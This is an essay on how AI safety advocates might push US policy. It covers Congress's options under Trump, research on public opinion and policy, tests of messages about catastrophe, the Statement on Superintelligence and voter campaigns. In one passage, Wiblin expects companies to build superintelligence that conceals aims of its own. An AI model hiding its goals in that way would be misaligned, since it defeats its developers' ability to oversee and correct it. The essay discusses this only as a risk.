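Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that Congress can do four useful things even without a majority large enough to override Trump on strict rules. It can start with measures that both parties already like. He thinks some of these could get 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, and that members of both parties would support requiring companies to stop China from stealing their models. He is less sure they would support whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and kill switches.

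Congress can also attach AI provisions to bills that keep the government running. Wiblin would use one to fund the federal body that tests AI models. Such bills are hard for a president to veto, but Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. He could veto another if Democrats added AI rules he disliked, but Republicans who wanted the rest of the bill would again have a reason to override him.

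Wiblin's third suggestion is that senators question nominees for government jobs involving AI and reject those whose views are far from their own. This gives the Senate some influence over how the administration uses its existing powers. But Trump chooses every nominee, and the Senate can't make him pick a safety advocate.

His fourth suggestion is that Congress hold hearings, where it could make company employees answer under oath about incidents, unpublished safety tests and the models they are training. Trump cannot veto a hearing. The majority party runs the committees, so an advocate may need to persuade only a chair and a few colleagues. A good hearing could also supply evidence for a later law.

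Wiblin doesn't think this is enough. He wants AI development to slow down while models are about as capable as people, so that companies have time to check whether a model's aims match what its makers intended. Without that time, he thinks companies are more likely than not to build superintelligence that conceals aims of its own. He guesses that changing Trump's mind or overriding him will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so he wants people to draft good legislation now and California to act in the meantime.

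His plan relies on an event that may not come, or may come too late. He acknowledges that a disaster could also make the public want to punish AI companies. Congress might then pass a badly designed law. Preparing is still sensible, because in September 2026 members of Congress mostly took up existing proposals.

### Whether public opinion moves policy

The best-known evidence against relying on public opinion comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. In 2014 they compared survey answers on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with what the federal government did in the four years after each survey. They estimated the separate influence of middle-income people, people near the top of the income scale, and interest groups.

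Gilens and Page found that, once they allowed for what rich people and interest groups wanted, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference to whether the government adopted a policy. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five rich Americans favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. Even when 80% of the public supported a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

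Other researchers soon questioned the first result. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien went through the same data and found that the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the rich got what they wanted 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir showed with simulations that the original method could miss real influence by the middle, because the two groups' opinions were so similar.

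Gilens and Page replied that ordinary people have no real influence if they get their way only when the rich agree with them. That is true, but the similarity between the two groups' preferences also makes it hard to show that the rich were in charge. A popular AI proposal doesn't automatically become law, and organised groups can block it. The finding about 80% support is particularly relevant because Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

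Voters' opinions can also come from politicians. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz followed the same people through election campaigns and found that they often chose a candidate first and adopted the candidate's policies afterwards. In an experiment by David Broockman and Daniel Butler, state legislators sent letters explaining their positions to randomly chosen constituents, and many recipients moved towards their legislator's view, even when the letter gave little justification.

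An advocate who convinces a popular politician may therefore convince some of that politician's voters too. The danger for AI safety is that Trump could turn Republicans against regulation. But he hasn't won most Republicans over on local data centres. He told communities that rejected them that they would become "backwards and poor", yet 52% of Republicans in the August survey opposed having one nearby. People may be less likely to follow leaders on what gets built near their homes than on an abstract question such as how to test a model.

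### Persuading citizens about catastrophe

In November 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public attitudes to AI, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best. The foundation thinks this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction to their own lives. It recommends mobilising people around everyday concerns, which should create demand for broader rules.

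The elections were an imperfect test of that advice. Everyday concerns got people to vote against data centres, but so far they have produced more demand for cheaper electricity than for rules on frontier models. The foundation also ran its test before the incidents of 2026 gave people real examples, so the same messages might do better now.

Getting people to believe in a danger seems easier than getting them to act on it. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, surveyed about 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands before and after showing them a video or article about AI risk. Most of the videos and articles made people more likely to name AI as a possible cause of human extinction. But answers given straight after a video or article are weak evidence of what people will believe or do months later.

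Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three larger experiments, with 10,800 people in total. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Advocates can therefore mention both. People still worried more about the present harms, as in Seismic's results.

The Statement on Superintelligence is the most prominent attempt to rally the public around the risk of catastrophe itself. The Future of Life Institute published it in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The first signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 people later signed.

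Unlike the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, this one asked for a specific policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. Sanders and Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim eleven months later. The statement may have made the bill easier to introduce by showing that people on the right and left would support a ban, though Sanders was already worried about AI. Signing a web page takes a minute, so 100,000 signatures worldwide are weak evidence that many people would base their vote on the issue.

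### Whether to campaign among voters

The backlash against data centres grew quickly, contrary to the usual complaint that public campaigns are slow. Reason describes data centres as practically a non-issue in 2025, and by the end of 2026 they had helped to end several political careers. By comparison, ControlAI spent 20 months gathering 125 supporters in British legislatures. But voters could see data centres and blame them for their bills, and no campaign can make a loss of control over AI visible in the same way before it happens.

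Steering a campaign toward a specific policy is harder. An adviser can tell a minister which clause of a bill to change, but an angry voter can only choose between candidates or answer yes or no on a ballot. Politicians then interpret the anger, and most will choose the easiest remedy that satisfies voters. Safety advocates would still need to brief politicians on what to do.

A campaign can also turn the issue into a party fight. Both parties' voters now want AI rules, which helps because a Senate bill needs at least four Republicans. If Democrats present their victory as a mandate against Trump's AI policy, Republican senators may find it harder to support the bill. Direct persuasion can be partisan too. Nearly all the members who answered Coxon's warning were Democrats. But a private meeting doesn't force a Republican to take sides in public.

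One argument for a campaign is that public pressure is harder for an opponent to remove than a leader's sympathy, because an executive can lobby a leader personally but can't lobby every voter in Ohio that way. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be much more frightened of voters than of the industry's money. That fear lasts only while voters stay interested, and members know from the October poll that few of them put data centres first.

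Public support also matters for legitimacy. Superintelligence would affect everyone, so people would have good reason to resent a ban, or a decision to go ahead, if they had no say in it. A rule that most voters understand and support may survive a change of government better than one that a few experts arranged with a minister. This gives advocates a reason to explain publicly what they are asking for in private, though it doesn't require them to wait for a mass movement before asking for an emergency brake.

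In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, according to CityNews. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making nuclear weapons. In 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution 278 to 149. The Senate didn't adopt it, and Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states the following year. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union eliminating a class of missiles, and historians still disagree about how much the movement influenced that decision.
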